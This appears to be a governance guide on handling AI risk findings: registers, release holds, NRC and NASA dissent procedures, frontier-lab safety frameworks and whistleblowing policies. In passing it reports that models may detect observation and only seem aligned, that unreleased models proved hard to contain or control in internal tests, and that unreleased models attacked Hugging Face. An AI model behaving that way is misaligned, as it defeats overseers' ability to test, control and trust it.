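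NIST suggests red-amber-green scales for severity and likelihood. They are quick to read, but if the two ratings are combined into one colour, a frequent nuisance and a rare suicide could both be rated amber. It is safer to rate severity first, keep likelihood in a separate column, and fully review the most severe findings even when they seem unlikely.

The product team knows the system best, but pressure to meet a launch date may bias its assessment. The Playbook's entry on engagement, which myctrl.tools' *MAP-5.2* reproduces, recommends that a team independent of design and development assess impacts, including their likelihood and magnitude. A smaller company could ask someone who works on another product to do this. If the product team and the independent assessor disagree, the register should show both ratings.

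Some findings don't need all this, such as a broken link that an engineer can simply fix. According to the law firm CMS's *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, the standard encourages organisations to use triage tools to decide when a full impact assessment is necessary, and a company can sort its findings in a similar way. But someone should occasionally check the findings rated minor, because giving a finding a low rating at the start is an easy way to avoid dealing with it.

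### Naming an owner and setting a deadline

The decision owner has to be able to approve the requested change and pay for it. For the chatbot, this is the product director. A fix that affects several products may need a more senior executive. If a fix depends on a customer, such as a city that would have to provide human advisers, it may need one owner at the company and another at the customer.

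Companies often name a committee or "the product team" as the owner of a finding instead of an individual. Committees are useful for advice and for settling disputes, but when nobody replies, it is unclear whom to chase. Individual owners may leave, so the register should give the owner's job title as well as a name, and the finding should pass to whoever takes over the job. A departing owner can go through the open entries with the successor, which takes an hour and prevents one of the most common ways findings get lost.

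Each finding needs a date for the decision and another for the change. Without a decision date, the owner can spend months "looking into it". In the example, the product director has ten working days to decide. If she misses that date, the finding goes to her manager under a rule already written in the register, so the researcher does not have to choose between giving up and appearing to complain about a colleague.

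The right deadline for a decision depends on the harm. Ten working days would be far too slow if a chatbot were encouraging users to hurt themselves. The company may need to switch off a feature within hours and debate the permanent fix later. For a finding made before launch, the decision date has to come before the release date. Whether anyone can hold the release until the decision is made depends on their formal power.

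Deadlines can also backfire. An owner with two days left and little evidence may refuse because refusing is quick. Allowing one extension helps, if it comes with a written reason and a temporary safeguard.

### Recording the decision and the reasons

NIST's *Manage*, the Playbook's chapter on responding to risks, gives four options. The company could avoid the chatbot's risk by stopping the chatbot from answering eligibility questions, mitigate it by changing how the chatbot handles them, transfer it through a contract that makes the city liable for wrong advice, or accept it and leave the chatbot unchanged. If the company transfers the risk, the claimant would still get the wrong answer. If it accepts or transfers the risk, NIST recommends documenting the risk that remains and having a procedure for telling the customers who use the system about it.

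Here is the finished entry in the invented register:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Second-language speakers get 14% wrong answers, others 5% (500 questions each) |
| Severity | High: about 126 eligible people a month wrongly told they cannot claim; hard to repair |
| Decision owner | Product director |
| Deadlines | Decision in 10 working days; human handover one week later; confirmation step six weeks later |
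| Decision | Mitigate: make both requested changes, but do not retrain the model |
| Reasons | Retraining would take five months and might not help; the confirmation step adds about 15 seconds per question |
| Later check | New test two weeks after the confirmation step; no more than 8% wrong for second-language speakers and no increase for others |

The director turned down retraining, which her engineers had suggested, and said why. If the confirmation step fails, the researchers can return to it without restarting the argument. Entries such as "noted", "working as intended" or "revisit next quarter" give them nothing to respond to. The reasons also need to be the real ones. If the director refused a fix because it would lower the number of questions answered, she should write that down, even if it makes company lawyers nervous. If the register omits commercial reasons, every refusal will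 seem to have been about evidence.

Twitter's image cropping is a case in which the company chose to avoid the risk. In September 2020, users posted examples suggesting that the software that cropped photos for previews favoured white faces over Black ones. Twitter answered that it had tested for bias before launch and found none. Three Twitter researchers then ran a larger analysis, *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021), in which they paired pictures of celebrities to see which person the software would keep. Twitter summarised the results as an 8% difference from equal treatment in favour of women over men, and 4% in favour of white people over Black people. The racial difference was larger among women (7%) than among men (2%).

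The researchers recommended letting users choose how to crop their photos, rather than accepting the 4% gap or adjusting the model until it closed. They argued that fairness metrics could not settle the matter, because automatic cropping took away people's choice about how to present themselves. In May 2021, Twitter's phone apps began showing photos of standard proportions in full, and the company publicly concluded that people were best placed to decide how to crop a picture.

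Unusually, the records are good enough to trace this finding from complaint to measurement to change. But the study was not the only reason for the change. Twitter had said in October 2020, before the full analysis, that it would rely less on automatic cropping, and public embarrassment must have contributed. The fix also took little work, since the company could show the whole picture.

### Testing the change

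A team can finish a fix without reducing the harm, so the chatbot team repeats its test with 500 new questions from each group. It uses new questions because engineers may have tuned the fix to the old ones. Second-language speakers now get wrong answers to 7% of their questions, and the rate for others is still 5%.

This is a real improvement, but the true rate for second-language speakers could be from about 5% to 9%, so the team cannot be sure it has met its 8% target. The product director keeps the entry open and orders a larger test in three months. The team also finds that the average wait for a human adviser has risen from 10 minutes to 25. Some people will give up waiting, and a test that only marks the chatbot's answers would miss them. The researchers go back to several of the original interviewees, who may notice other problems nobody thought to measure.

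The team has to set the target before it sees the results. Otherwise, a team that hoped for 8% and got 11% can call the result "substantial progress" and close the finding. NIST also recommends keeping a database of system changes, with the reason for each and how the team tested it. This matters for AI products because a later model update can accidentally undo a fix. For the same reason, the chatbot's question set should become part of the routine tests for every new version.

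### Telling the people consulted

People who describe how a system failed them rarely hear what happened next. NIST's Playbook warns of "participation washing", where consultation gives an appearance of involvement, and suggests that a company be open from the start about why it is consulting people. A company that has already decided to keep a feature should not invite people to debate whether it should exist.

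The chatbot researchers send each interviewee a one-page letter in the language they prefer. It lists what the company changed, what it refused to change and why, and gives a contact for anyone who thinks the new version is no better. If the company is afraid to explain a refusal to the people it affects, it may need to reconsider its reasons. The researchers can leave out other people's private information and details of security flaws that could help an attacker, and note in the letter that they have done so.

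Meta's response to a review of its conduct in Israel and Palestine is an example of a public reply. After Meta's Oversight Board called for an independent review, the consultancy BSR examined how the company had moderated content during the violence of May 2021. In its September 2022 report, BSR concluded that Meta's actions appeared to have harmed Palestinian users' freedom of expression, among other rights. Meta had wrongly removed proportionally more content in Arabic than in Hebrew, and it had software to detect hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. BSR found no intentional bias in the company as a whole, but it found policies and practices that had biased effects.

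BSR made 21 recommendations, and Meta published an answer to each. It committed to implementing ten and partly implementing four, said it would assess the feasibility of six, and rejected one, which was to fund public research on how counterterrorism law should relate to platforms' rules. The published answers are close to a public findings register that outsiders could return to later. But "assessing feasibility" left more than a quarter of the recommendations without a decision.

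One of the promises was Hebrew detection software, and in September 2023 Meta reported that it had achieved this goal. The following month, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had acknowledged internally that it was not using the software on Instagram comments, because it lacked enough data for the software to work properly there. Meta had reported the work as done while an important part of the harm remained. In December 2023, Human Rights Watch documented 1,050 cases of Meta removing or otherwise suppressing content about the conflict, all but one of which involved peaceful support for Palestinians. These cases show that users were still reporting the kind of harm BSR had described, but because Human Rights Watch had asked the public to send them in, they don't show how common wrongful removals were or whether they had become more frequent since 2021.

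### Measuring whether findings lead to change

The same confusion between finishing a task and reducing a harm can affect a whole register. Six months after the interviews, the chatbot company reports that it has closed 16 of its 18 findings, or 89%. The team changed the chatbot's behavior in response to three of the 16. It added text to a help page for five, merged three with other entries as duplicates, and rejected three with reasons. It moved the remaining two to a list for "a future release" and closed them without a decision. Of the two open findings, one is still waiting for an answer. The other, about second-language speakers, led to the biggest change but lowers the closure rate because the team is still running tests.

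| Measure | Result in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 16 of 18 (89%) | Includes findings that nobody decided |
| Decided, with written reasons | 12 of 18 (67%) | The reasons may be poor |
| Led to a change in the product | 4 of 18 (22%) | A trivial change counts as much as a large one |
| Led to a change, and a new test found less harm | 2 of 18 (11%) | Favours harms that are easy to measure |

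The 22% alone does not show that the company handled the findings badly. Duplicates should not count, which raises the share to 4 of 15, and some refusals will have been right. A help page may be the best answer to a finding about a confusing term, but it is unlikely to help much with wrong advice, because most people who believe the chatbot will not check. Whether the severe findings led to change matters more than the overall share. If the company rated five findings as high severity and changed the product for only one of them, the register would look much worse than the 22% suggests.

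Any of these measures can encourage the wrong behavior once managers' bonuses depend on it. Teams with a target for closing findings may close them without making a decision, and researchers with a target for product changes may submit easy requests. It would be better to publish all four figures inside the company and have someone outside the product team reread a sample of closed entries each quarter, starting with the severe ones. That person can also check how long decisions took and whether the people consulted received an answer.

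Such registers would also show how often findings lead to nothing, which the interviews and surveys do not. A company with a complete register could quickly calculate its own rate.

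## Who can stop or delay a release

A product may launch even if the findings register shows that nobody has answered a serious finding. Staff can prevent this only if the company has given someone the power to hold the launch. A company can grant this power in five main ways, which it can combine.

| Arrangement | Who holds the power | What triggers it | Who can overrule it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
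| Required sign-off | A named reviewer outside the product team | Every release of a certain kind | Usually a senior executive | The reviewer signs because everyone is waiting |
| Release threshold fixed in advance | Whoever judges the test results | A result past the threshold | Whoever can rewrite the threshold | The tests miss the harm, or executives move the line |
| Right to pause work | Any employee, or a few named ones | A danger that seems too urgent for the usual route | A senior manager, after a quick review | People are afraid to use it |
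| Independent review body | A committee that reports to the chief executive or the board | A referral or a fixed schedule | The chief executive or the board | It only advises, or hears about the product too late |
| Dissent procedure | The employee, who can demand a reasoned reply | Disagreement with a decision | The final decision-maker | The launch goes ahead during the review |

When a release requires sign-off, the person who wants to launch has to escalate any disagreement. Suppose the company with the benefits chatbot requires its head of user research to sign the test results before each new version goes to a city. She refuses because second-language speakers are again getting wrong answers to 12% of their questions. The product director has to persuade her or ask the chief executive to overrule her. The requirement fails if she first sees the results the evening before launch, or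 if her bonus depends on the launch date.

Exceptions can also weaken a sign-off rule. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants, can formally decline to concur with a draft document. But a manager with a "compelling reason" could issue the document before anyone had finished evaluating the objection. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal NRC review, recommended that managers at least coordinate with the office that runs the non-concurrence procedure first.

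A release threshold lets a company decide what would stop or limit a release before it has a finished model and a launch date. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out "Critical" cybersecurity capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Nobody had to prove that the model was dangerous, which helps people arguing for caution when tests are inconclusive. But crossing a threshold need not block a release completely. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI would release Astra broadly but at first limit its most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers.

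Thresholds depend on reliable tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who warned in September that models can increasingly detect when someone is watching them, so they may seem aligned when they are not. Thresholds also don't help with harms for which nobody has set one, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) points out that some companies define acceptable risk relative to what their competitors have deployed, so a rival's careless launch could loosen the standard.

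The best-known pause right comes from Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to call for help, and the line stops if the team can't fix the problem in time. Most stops are short, so using the cord is an ordinary part of the job. Pausing an AI launch that executives have announced to investors is much harder. A pause right is more likely to work if it applies to things a company can easily restart, such as a gradual rollout or a test run, and if the pause ends automatically after a day or two unless a reviewer extends it.

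A review body can be internal or external. Homewood and colleagues propose that outside reviewers check whether a frontier developer is following its own safety framework. They note that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management, though employees may also censor themselves. If the reviewers find a breach, the company could delay certain actions until it complies in all areas, delay them until it complies in key areas, or, in the paper's "minimalist" version, delay nothing. These reviewers don't assess whether the framework is strict enough, so a company with a weak one could pass.

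### The NRC's Differing Professional Opinion programme

The NRC has two dissent procedures. Non-concurrence is for drafts, and the Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) programme is for positions the agency has already adopted. The NRC (2023) set out the DPO steps in a directive that July:

1. The employee normally discusses the disagreement with managers first, then files a form. It describes the agency's position, the employee's own view, what could happen if the agency does not change course, and some alternatives.
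2. The programme manager screens the form within 10 business days, and may spend another 10 trying to broker an agreement.
3. Within 10 more, the agency sets up a panel, normally of three people. One comes from a list the employee can supply. The chair cannot be the employee's supervisor or that supervisor's boss, and people who helped form the disputed position stay off the panel if possible.
4. The panel agrees a written summary of the issues with the employee, investigates, and reports within 75 business days.
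5. The director of the office that took the disputed position, or a deputy, decides within 30 business days and gives written reasons. The panel's recommendations are not binding.
6. The employee has 15 business days to appeal to the agency's executive director for operations or, for some offices, to the commissioners. An appeal should take no more than 77.

The time goals for the steps before an appeal add up to 135 business days, or about six months, and an appeal could bring the total to more than ten months. Managers can extend these goals. Employees may prepare their case during working hours and can ask for the file to be made public. Contractors can file but not appeal. Allegations of misconduct go to the inspector general instead.

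The procedure guarantees the employee a serious answer but not a veto. Filing a DPO does not in itself suspend the disputed position, although senior officials are supposed to act when a submission seems to raise an immediate safety problem. The employee must also keep doing the work that follows from the decision. The biggest weakness is in the fifth step, where the person who decides usually runs the office whose position is being challenged, even though the panel is independent.

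Harrison's review gathered more than 400 complaints and worries about the two procedures. Employees who had filed objections worried mainly about whether the process worked, while the managers who decided them worried mainly about how much time it took. Interviewees widely agreed that the NRC should keep both procedures even if they never changed a decision, because staff need a formal way to state a view and get a response.

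The managers' complaint has since had more influence. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to keep any delay caused by a dissent proportionate to the safety issue. In response, the NRC described a new process that rates each issue as low, medium or high significance. Staff document and close the low ones, review the medium ones, and send the high ones to other procedures. The new process has no appeal. The agency justified this by noting that employees had filed 63 differing professional opinions since 2008 and appealed 25, and that only one appeal had changed the outcome.

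That record is weaker evidence than it looks. One success in 25 could mean that the first decisions were nearly always right, or that senior officials nearly always backed their subordinates. The possibility of an appeal may have made the first decision-maker more careful. One corrected mistake about a nuclear plant might also justify many failed appeals. The figures leave out how many of the 63 succeeded at the first attempt, which would be more useful to know.

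Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reported on 6 March that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now aims to finish reviewing a differing professional opinion (DPO) in 11 to 21 business days. Some of the time saved should come from letting assigned staff work only on the review, which they previously fitted around their normal jobs. The NRC had tried the new process on two cases, both non-concurrences rather than DPOs. They took 7.5 business days on average, though faster reviews are not necessarily better.

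A formal right to dissent also does not remove the fear of using it. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, reports that in a 2015 staff survey only 68% of Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) employees said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation. Twenty per cent had heard of someone who met a negative reaction in the past year after raising a differing view. These surveys typically had response rates of nearly 80%, so the figures are fairly solid. The surveys of people who had filed a differing professional opinion, a formal dissent, are almost useless because about nine people answered in 2013 and perhaps only one in 2016. The figures come from an internal NRC study of reprisal. Its cover memo, released in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018),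 states that the study did not assess the dissent procedures.

An AI company could copy the panel, the employee's say in choosing it, and the agreed summary of the issues. The summary makes it harder for a manager to answer a different question from the one the employee asked. But the old timetable would be too slow. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and rejected its successor within one month, so a six-month review would have ended long after both decisions.

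### NASA after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven people on board. Foam had hit its wing during launch, and managers had not followed up on engineers' requests for pictures of the damage. NASA (2013) traces two of its reforms, independent technical authorities and the protection of dissenting opinions, to the report of the board that investigated the accident.

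Technical authorities are people outside a project's chain of command who oversee its technical decisions. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* list three kinds: engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medical. Project managers control the budget and schedule, but they cannot punish technical authorities by cutting their funding, which comes from outside the project. Under NASA's rules for space flight projects, a manager who wants to accept a remaining safety risk needs the relevant technical authority to agree that it is acceptable. If the risk is to human life, the people who will bear it, or their representatives, must also consent.

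The technical authorities also guide formal dissents through the process. NASA (2023) defines a formal dissent, which it called a "dissenting opinion" until 2020, as a substantive disagreement with a decision that an individual judges to be against the agency's interests and important enough for higher management to review promptly. An earlier NASA training presentation, *Dissenting Opinion Process*, explains that the dissenter needs a sound rationale and must specifically ask for the process. An engineer who just thinks another option is better, or who dislikes a decision but can live with it, does not have sufficient grounds.

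The two sides then write a joint document that sets out the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. It goes to the next level of management, and a dissenter who is still unsatisfied can take it higher, eventually to the NASA Administrator. This has an advantage over the NRC's old procedure, because somebody above the original decision-maker has to deal with the objection from the start. But work doesn't always stop while the objection is being considered. NASA prefers to resolve a disagreement between a project manager and a technical authority before acting, but the manager may proceed at risk after informing the next level of management.

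How well this works is unclear. The training presentation claims that dissenting opinions have led to change in numerous cases. This is encouraging, but the claim comes from the agency itself and doesn't include the share of dissents that did. Harrison's comparison of the NRC with other organisations lists only one performance measure for NASA's process, a set of questions in its safety culture surveys.

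The consent rule is the hardest part to apply to AI. Astronauts know the risk and can refuse to fly, but the people a chatbot may harm are often members of the public who have never heard of the test results, and the company cannot ask all of them. Stakeholder engagement is the nearest substitute for their consent, which is one reason to let the staff who run it sign off on a release or refuse to.

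### What the AI companies' frameworks provide

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks that describe which dangerous capabilities they test for and what protections each level of capability requires. Twelve companies had one by May 2025, according to Homewood and colleagues. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. In the 2025 versions below, executives or corporate committees make the decisions.

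| Framework | Who decides | Who advises or oversees | How staff may object |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends; the board can reverse the decision | Raise concerns about breaches or implementation under a general company policy |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together | Internal and external experts comment; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust see a deployment decision before it takes effect | Report suspected breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the board if the report concerns that officer |
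| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Corporate governance bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council | Teams that prepare the argument that a model is safe | No route in the framework |

None of these versions gives a safety team a veto. The reporting routes for staff mainly cover claims that the company has broken or misapplied its framework. They include nothing like the NRC's panel for an employee who thinks the company is following its framework but that the framework is too lax. OpenAI's version does let employees ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, so they can at least see whether executives took the advice.

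Companies revise these documents often, so anyone relying on one should check the current text. Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision extended its safety reviews to some large internal deployments. Anthropic's February 2026 version dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page report. Axios reported the company's position that no pause on its most capable models would be required if it followed the safeguards in that report.

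The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a stricter written rule for "Critical" capabilities, which required the company to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI both writes the safeguards and judges whether they are adequate.

### The employees' doubts of November 2026

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November), drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and were difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Employees also feared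 that executives would put profit ahead of safety, and several felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and cited a recent model whose initial training it had delayed to improve security. Wright adds that after Anthropic's stock market debut the week before, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary over training and deployment and not to give in to business or political pressure.

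The story shows that the disagreement is real and includes people with direct knowledge of the models. It can't show what most employees think, because two dozen sources, though a lot for a news story, are a small share of the two workforces, and people with serious doubts are more likely to talk to a reporter. The companies' replies are also hard to assess because, apart from the training delay, both are promises about future decisions. As Mills reports them, neither reply mentions any new power for employees to object.

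Some people at the companies favour keeping the strongest models for internal use, but this would leave much of the danger in place. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic already uses the unreleased "Model 2" heavily for coding, data generation and work by AI agents, and has no plans to release it. The models that attacked Hugging Face were also unreleased, so a right to stop releases would not have helped. Staff therefore also need some power over training runs, tests and internal use.

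### A staff veto or an executive decision

The best argument for a staff veto is that the people who run the tests know things executives don't. They have seen the failures that a two-page summary leaves out, and they know which tests they had to cut short. They also have less to do with sales. For example, the executives who rejected the two OpenAI employees' warning about monitoring were trying to keep a release on schedule. A pause might not have prevented the later attacks, but it would have given somebody time to check the monitoring.

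Many employees own shares and so also gain from a successful launch, which limits their independence. Some already have informal power because their company may not want to lose a researcher it would struggle to replace. Formal rights matter most for contractors and others who lack this power.

One argument for letting executives decide on releases is that they can be held accountable. A board can dismiss a chief executive who releases something dangerous, and a regulator or court can pursue the company. It is less clear who would be accountable if an anonymous committee blocked a useful medical tool for a year. Delay can also do harm, for example when a new version fixes a fault that is hurting users of the old one.

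Expert disagreement is a bigger problem for a veto. The insiders in Mills's story disagreed about whether the control problem was fixable. If any employee could permanently block a release, the most worried person in the company would decide whether each release went ahead. If the decision required a majority of the safety team, executives could change the result by changing whom they hired.

These objections are much stronger against a permanent veto than against a temporary hold. A company can usually recover from a mistaken two-week delay, but it cannot take back a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) once it has published them. A sensible compromise would let two senior evaluators hold a release, a training run or an internal deployment for ten working days. Only the chief executive could lift the hold early, in writing, with a copy to the board. For the gravest risks, the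 company could follow NASA's example and require the agreement of a technical authority whose budget and pay the product side does not control, and whom only the board can overrule. For lawful, diffuse harms, where a hold would be hard to justify, staff could file a dissent, and the company would have to reply before launch.

Executives could still get around such a system by keeping bad news from evaluators or appointing people who never object. Counting holds would not be enough to detect this, because a year without one might mean that the releases were safe or that the evaluators were afraid. Harrison found wide agreement at the NRC that formal dissents can similarly rise or fall for good or bad reasons. Someone outside the product team would have to ask the evaluators privately whether they had wanted to hold a release and, if so, why they had not.

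## How to build and run an internal reporting channel

A dissent procedure works when both sides accept the facts but disagree about what to do. It is much less useful when someone, perhaps the person who would answer the dissent, has hidden the facts. For those cases, a company needs a reporting channel run by people who are outside the product team and can investigate what happened.

A finding stops being product work and becomes a report when:

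- someone conceals it, for example by deleting it from the findings register or telling a researcher not to write it down
- the company misdescribes it to a regulator, a customer or the public
- the managers responsible ignore it even though the danger is serious
- someone punishes the person who raised it

In the invented benefits chatbot example, suppose the company releases the version that its head of user research refused to sign. If the chief executive overruled her in writing, she has lost an argument, and a formal dissent is the right way to pursue it. But suppose the company then sends the city a quarterly report that gives a 5% error rate for all users, when second-language speakers are getting wrong answers to 12% of their questions. The company has misled a public body, and an evaluator who notices has grounds to report it.

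Staff can find it hard to tell whether managers have ignored a finding. The two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring got a reply, but it was about keeping the release on time. A reply that doesn't deal with the danger should count as ignoring the finding. Staff who are unsure should be able to use the channel anyway, because sending a misdirected report back to the product team takes little time.

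### Running the channel

The main international guidance is ISO 37002, *Whistleblowing management systems — Guidelines* (2021). It sets out four steps, which are receiving reports, assessing them, addressing them and concluding the case. Its guiding principles are trust, impartiality and protection. It is for organisations of every kind, so an AI company has to work out the technical parts for itself.

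The channel should be open to anyone who might see the harm, including contractors, former employees and outside testers. Contractors who label data are easy to forget because they often work for another firm and can't log in to the company's intranet. A public web page in the languages they speak would give them a way to report. It would also let the benefits advisers who marked the chatbot's answers report that someone had altered their marks.

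Anonymous reporting needs a way for the investigator to write back. Without one, an investigator who receives "the figures sent to the city are false" can't ask which figures, and will probably have to close the case. Typically, an outside vendor runs a web form that gives the reporter a case number and a password. The reporter logs in later to read and answer questions, and the company never sees a name or an internet address. The reporter should still avoid using a work laptop, since the employer may record what happens on it.

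Within a few days, someone should acknowledge the report and decide who will handle it. EU law allows seven days for the acknowledgement and three months for feedback. Whoever does this triage must be outside the line of management accused in the report. In the example, a compliance officer who answers to the product director can't take the case. If the general counsel approved the report to the city, the legal department can't take it either, and the case should go to an outside investigator chosen by the board.

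Whoever does the triage must also decide whether anything has to stop immediately and work out what evidence might disappear. AI companies replace models often and may keep logs for only a few weeks. Before anyone questions the product director, the investigator should have copies of the model version in use, the 1,000 test questions, the raw marks and every draft of the report to the city.

The investigation usually has two parts. An evaluator from another product reruns the tests and confirms the 12%. Someone used to interviewing people then works out how 12% became 5%. A sales manager may have copied the figure for other users from an old table without understanding it, which would call for better checks. If the drafts show that he had the right figure and replaced it, the deception was deliberate. In both cases the company needs to correct its report to the city, and it can do so before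 deciding whom to blame.

The company should tell the evaluator who reported the matter what the outcome was, even if privacy law prevents it from giving details of any discipline. She can judge whether the channel worked if the company tells her "We corrected the report to the city on 4 June and told it which earlier reports had the same error", but not if it says only "We have taken appropriate action".

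Protection from retaliation has to continue after the case closes. Under ISO 37002, the harm can include omissions, such as leaving someone out of a promotion round. At an AI company, it could also include giving the reporter less computing time for experiments or quietly removing them from a launch review. A manager can give a plausible reason for any one of these, so it helps if someone outside the department compares the reporter's ratings, pay and assignments with those of similar colleagues for at least a year. This comparison is difficult when the reporter is anonymous, so the case handler should explain to the reporter that giving their name to one person may allow more protection.

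The people who run the channel need direct access to the board, as ISO 37002 recommends. This access matters most when a report accuses the chief executive. The board should also see regular counts of reports, outcomes and overdue cases, since executives may not tell it that several people have reported concerns about the same model.

### What AI companies have published

OpenAI has published the most about its whistleblowing policy. In October 2024, after controversy over its non-disparagement agreements, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its policy, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, is a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies and campaigns for companies to publish these policies. OpenAI's original policy was three pages long, and the January 2026 version has 13.

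| Company | What it has published | Who may report | Anonymous reports | Who receives them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy | Employees, contractors and others who provide services | Yes | Compliance team, for AI safety concerns; several options for misconduct |
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Employees and board members; apparently also research partners | Yes | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report concerns that officer |
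| xAI | Brief promises in its safety framework | Employees | Yes | Not published |
| Microsoft | Brief promise in its safety framework | Employees | Yes | The company's existing channels |
| Google DeepMind | No full policy | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Meta | No full policy | Not published | Not published | Not published |

The policy OpenAI (2026) adopted in January separates misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns". For misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and, barring extenuating circumstances, gives an update within 30 days. An investigator gathers documents, interviews people and works out whether anyone broke a law or a company rule. After cases such as retaliation or harassment, someone may check on the reporter 30 to 45 days later.

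An AI safety concern gets a weaker review, which the policy says is "not considered a formal investigation". The compliance team consults experts and checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. It may refer the concern to senior leaders, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The policy sets no deadline for the review, though the compliance team will tell the reporter when it is over.

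OpenAI's reason is that safety questions often involve good-faith disagreement and need a lot of context. That is a fair reason when the dispute is about whether a model needs another week of testing, but less convincing when the claim is that someone hid a test result. However, the policy treats *intentional* violations of the company's AI rules as misconduct, so an employee who believes that a colleague deliberately skipped a required test should say so plainly and report it as misconduct, which brings the deadlines and an investigator. If the employee describes it as "gaps in our testing" instead, the report could end up in the slower process.

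OpenAI's policy also covers contractors, but a footnote directs them to report to their own employer first unless the matter involves OpenAI's employees or is an emergency. A labelling firm that wants to keep OpenAI as a customer may be reluctant to pass the report on. The ban on retaliation also excludes "honest feedback or performance management", which is reasonable in principle, but a hostile manager could easily use it as an excuse to retaliate.

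Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that the policy covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, while separate unpublished policies cover other violations of law and misconduct. Reports go through software from the hotline company NAVEX to the Responsible Scaling Officer. In May 2025, that officer was also one of the two people who decided whether to release a model, so an employee who thinks a release broke the Responsible Scaling Policy may have to report it to someone who approved it. Reports about the officer went to the board under the May 2025 framework but now go to Anthropic's president, who may be more accessible but is less independent.

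Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also lists an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum where staff can suggest safety improvements. Keeping the two separate is sensible, because an urgent report could otherwise wait behind routine suggestions.

xAI has published much less about its policy. In its safety framework, the company promises that employees may report breaches anonymously and will be protected from retaliation. Its fuller policy is private and applies only to employees, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 01* (2025). Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) lets employees report concerns about AI governance through existing channels, anonymously if they wish.

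As of January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published a full whistleblowing policy. Google and Meta have general codes of conduct and reporting lines, but a code that mainly covers bribery and harassment is little help to an engineer who wants to know who would investigate a falsified safety test. California now requires large frontier developers to run an anonymous channel, so some of these companies may have better arrangements than they have published.

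### How outsiders rate the policies

AIWI reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy with whistleblowing specialists, including the convenor of ISO 37002, and sent the company its criticisms. OpenAI said it had already started revising the policy. AIWI found that the 2026 version at least partly met eight of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. Some large gaps remained, as the policy has no appeal for someone who disagrees with the outcome, and it is unclear how independent the compliance team is from the legal department and executives. AIWI also noted that the policy lacks several commitments that California law requires, such as monthly updates to the person who reported.

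Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* questioned how much of OpenAI's earlier policy was serious and how much was public relations. The legal department's role is a recurring worry because a company lawyer who receives a report has a duty to the company, which may want to limit its liability. Lawyers can still help, since they know when a problem is illegal and can get executives' attention quickly. But a lawyer who will defend the company if the employee who made the report sues should not run the investigation.

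The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, rates companies' whistleblowing policies as part of its AI Safety Index. Its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scores eight companies on individual features. Three got 10 for an explicit ban on retaliation with examples, but only one got 10 for stating that NDAs and non-disparagement agreements can't prevent safety reports. All eight got zero both for monitoring retaliation for 12 months after an investigation and for protecting the staff who handle reports. The scores date from November 2025, before OpenAI revised its policy and Anthropic published its own. OpenAI's new check for retaliation after 30 to 45 days would still fall well short of 12 months.

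These ratings mostly measure what companies promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored xAI at 75% for its speak-up culture based on two sentences in its framework, while noting that they lacked detail. A rating based on what happened to the last ten people who reported something would be far more useful, but outsiders can't produce one because no frontier developer publishes the necessary figures.

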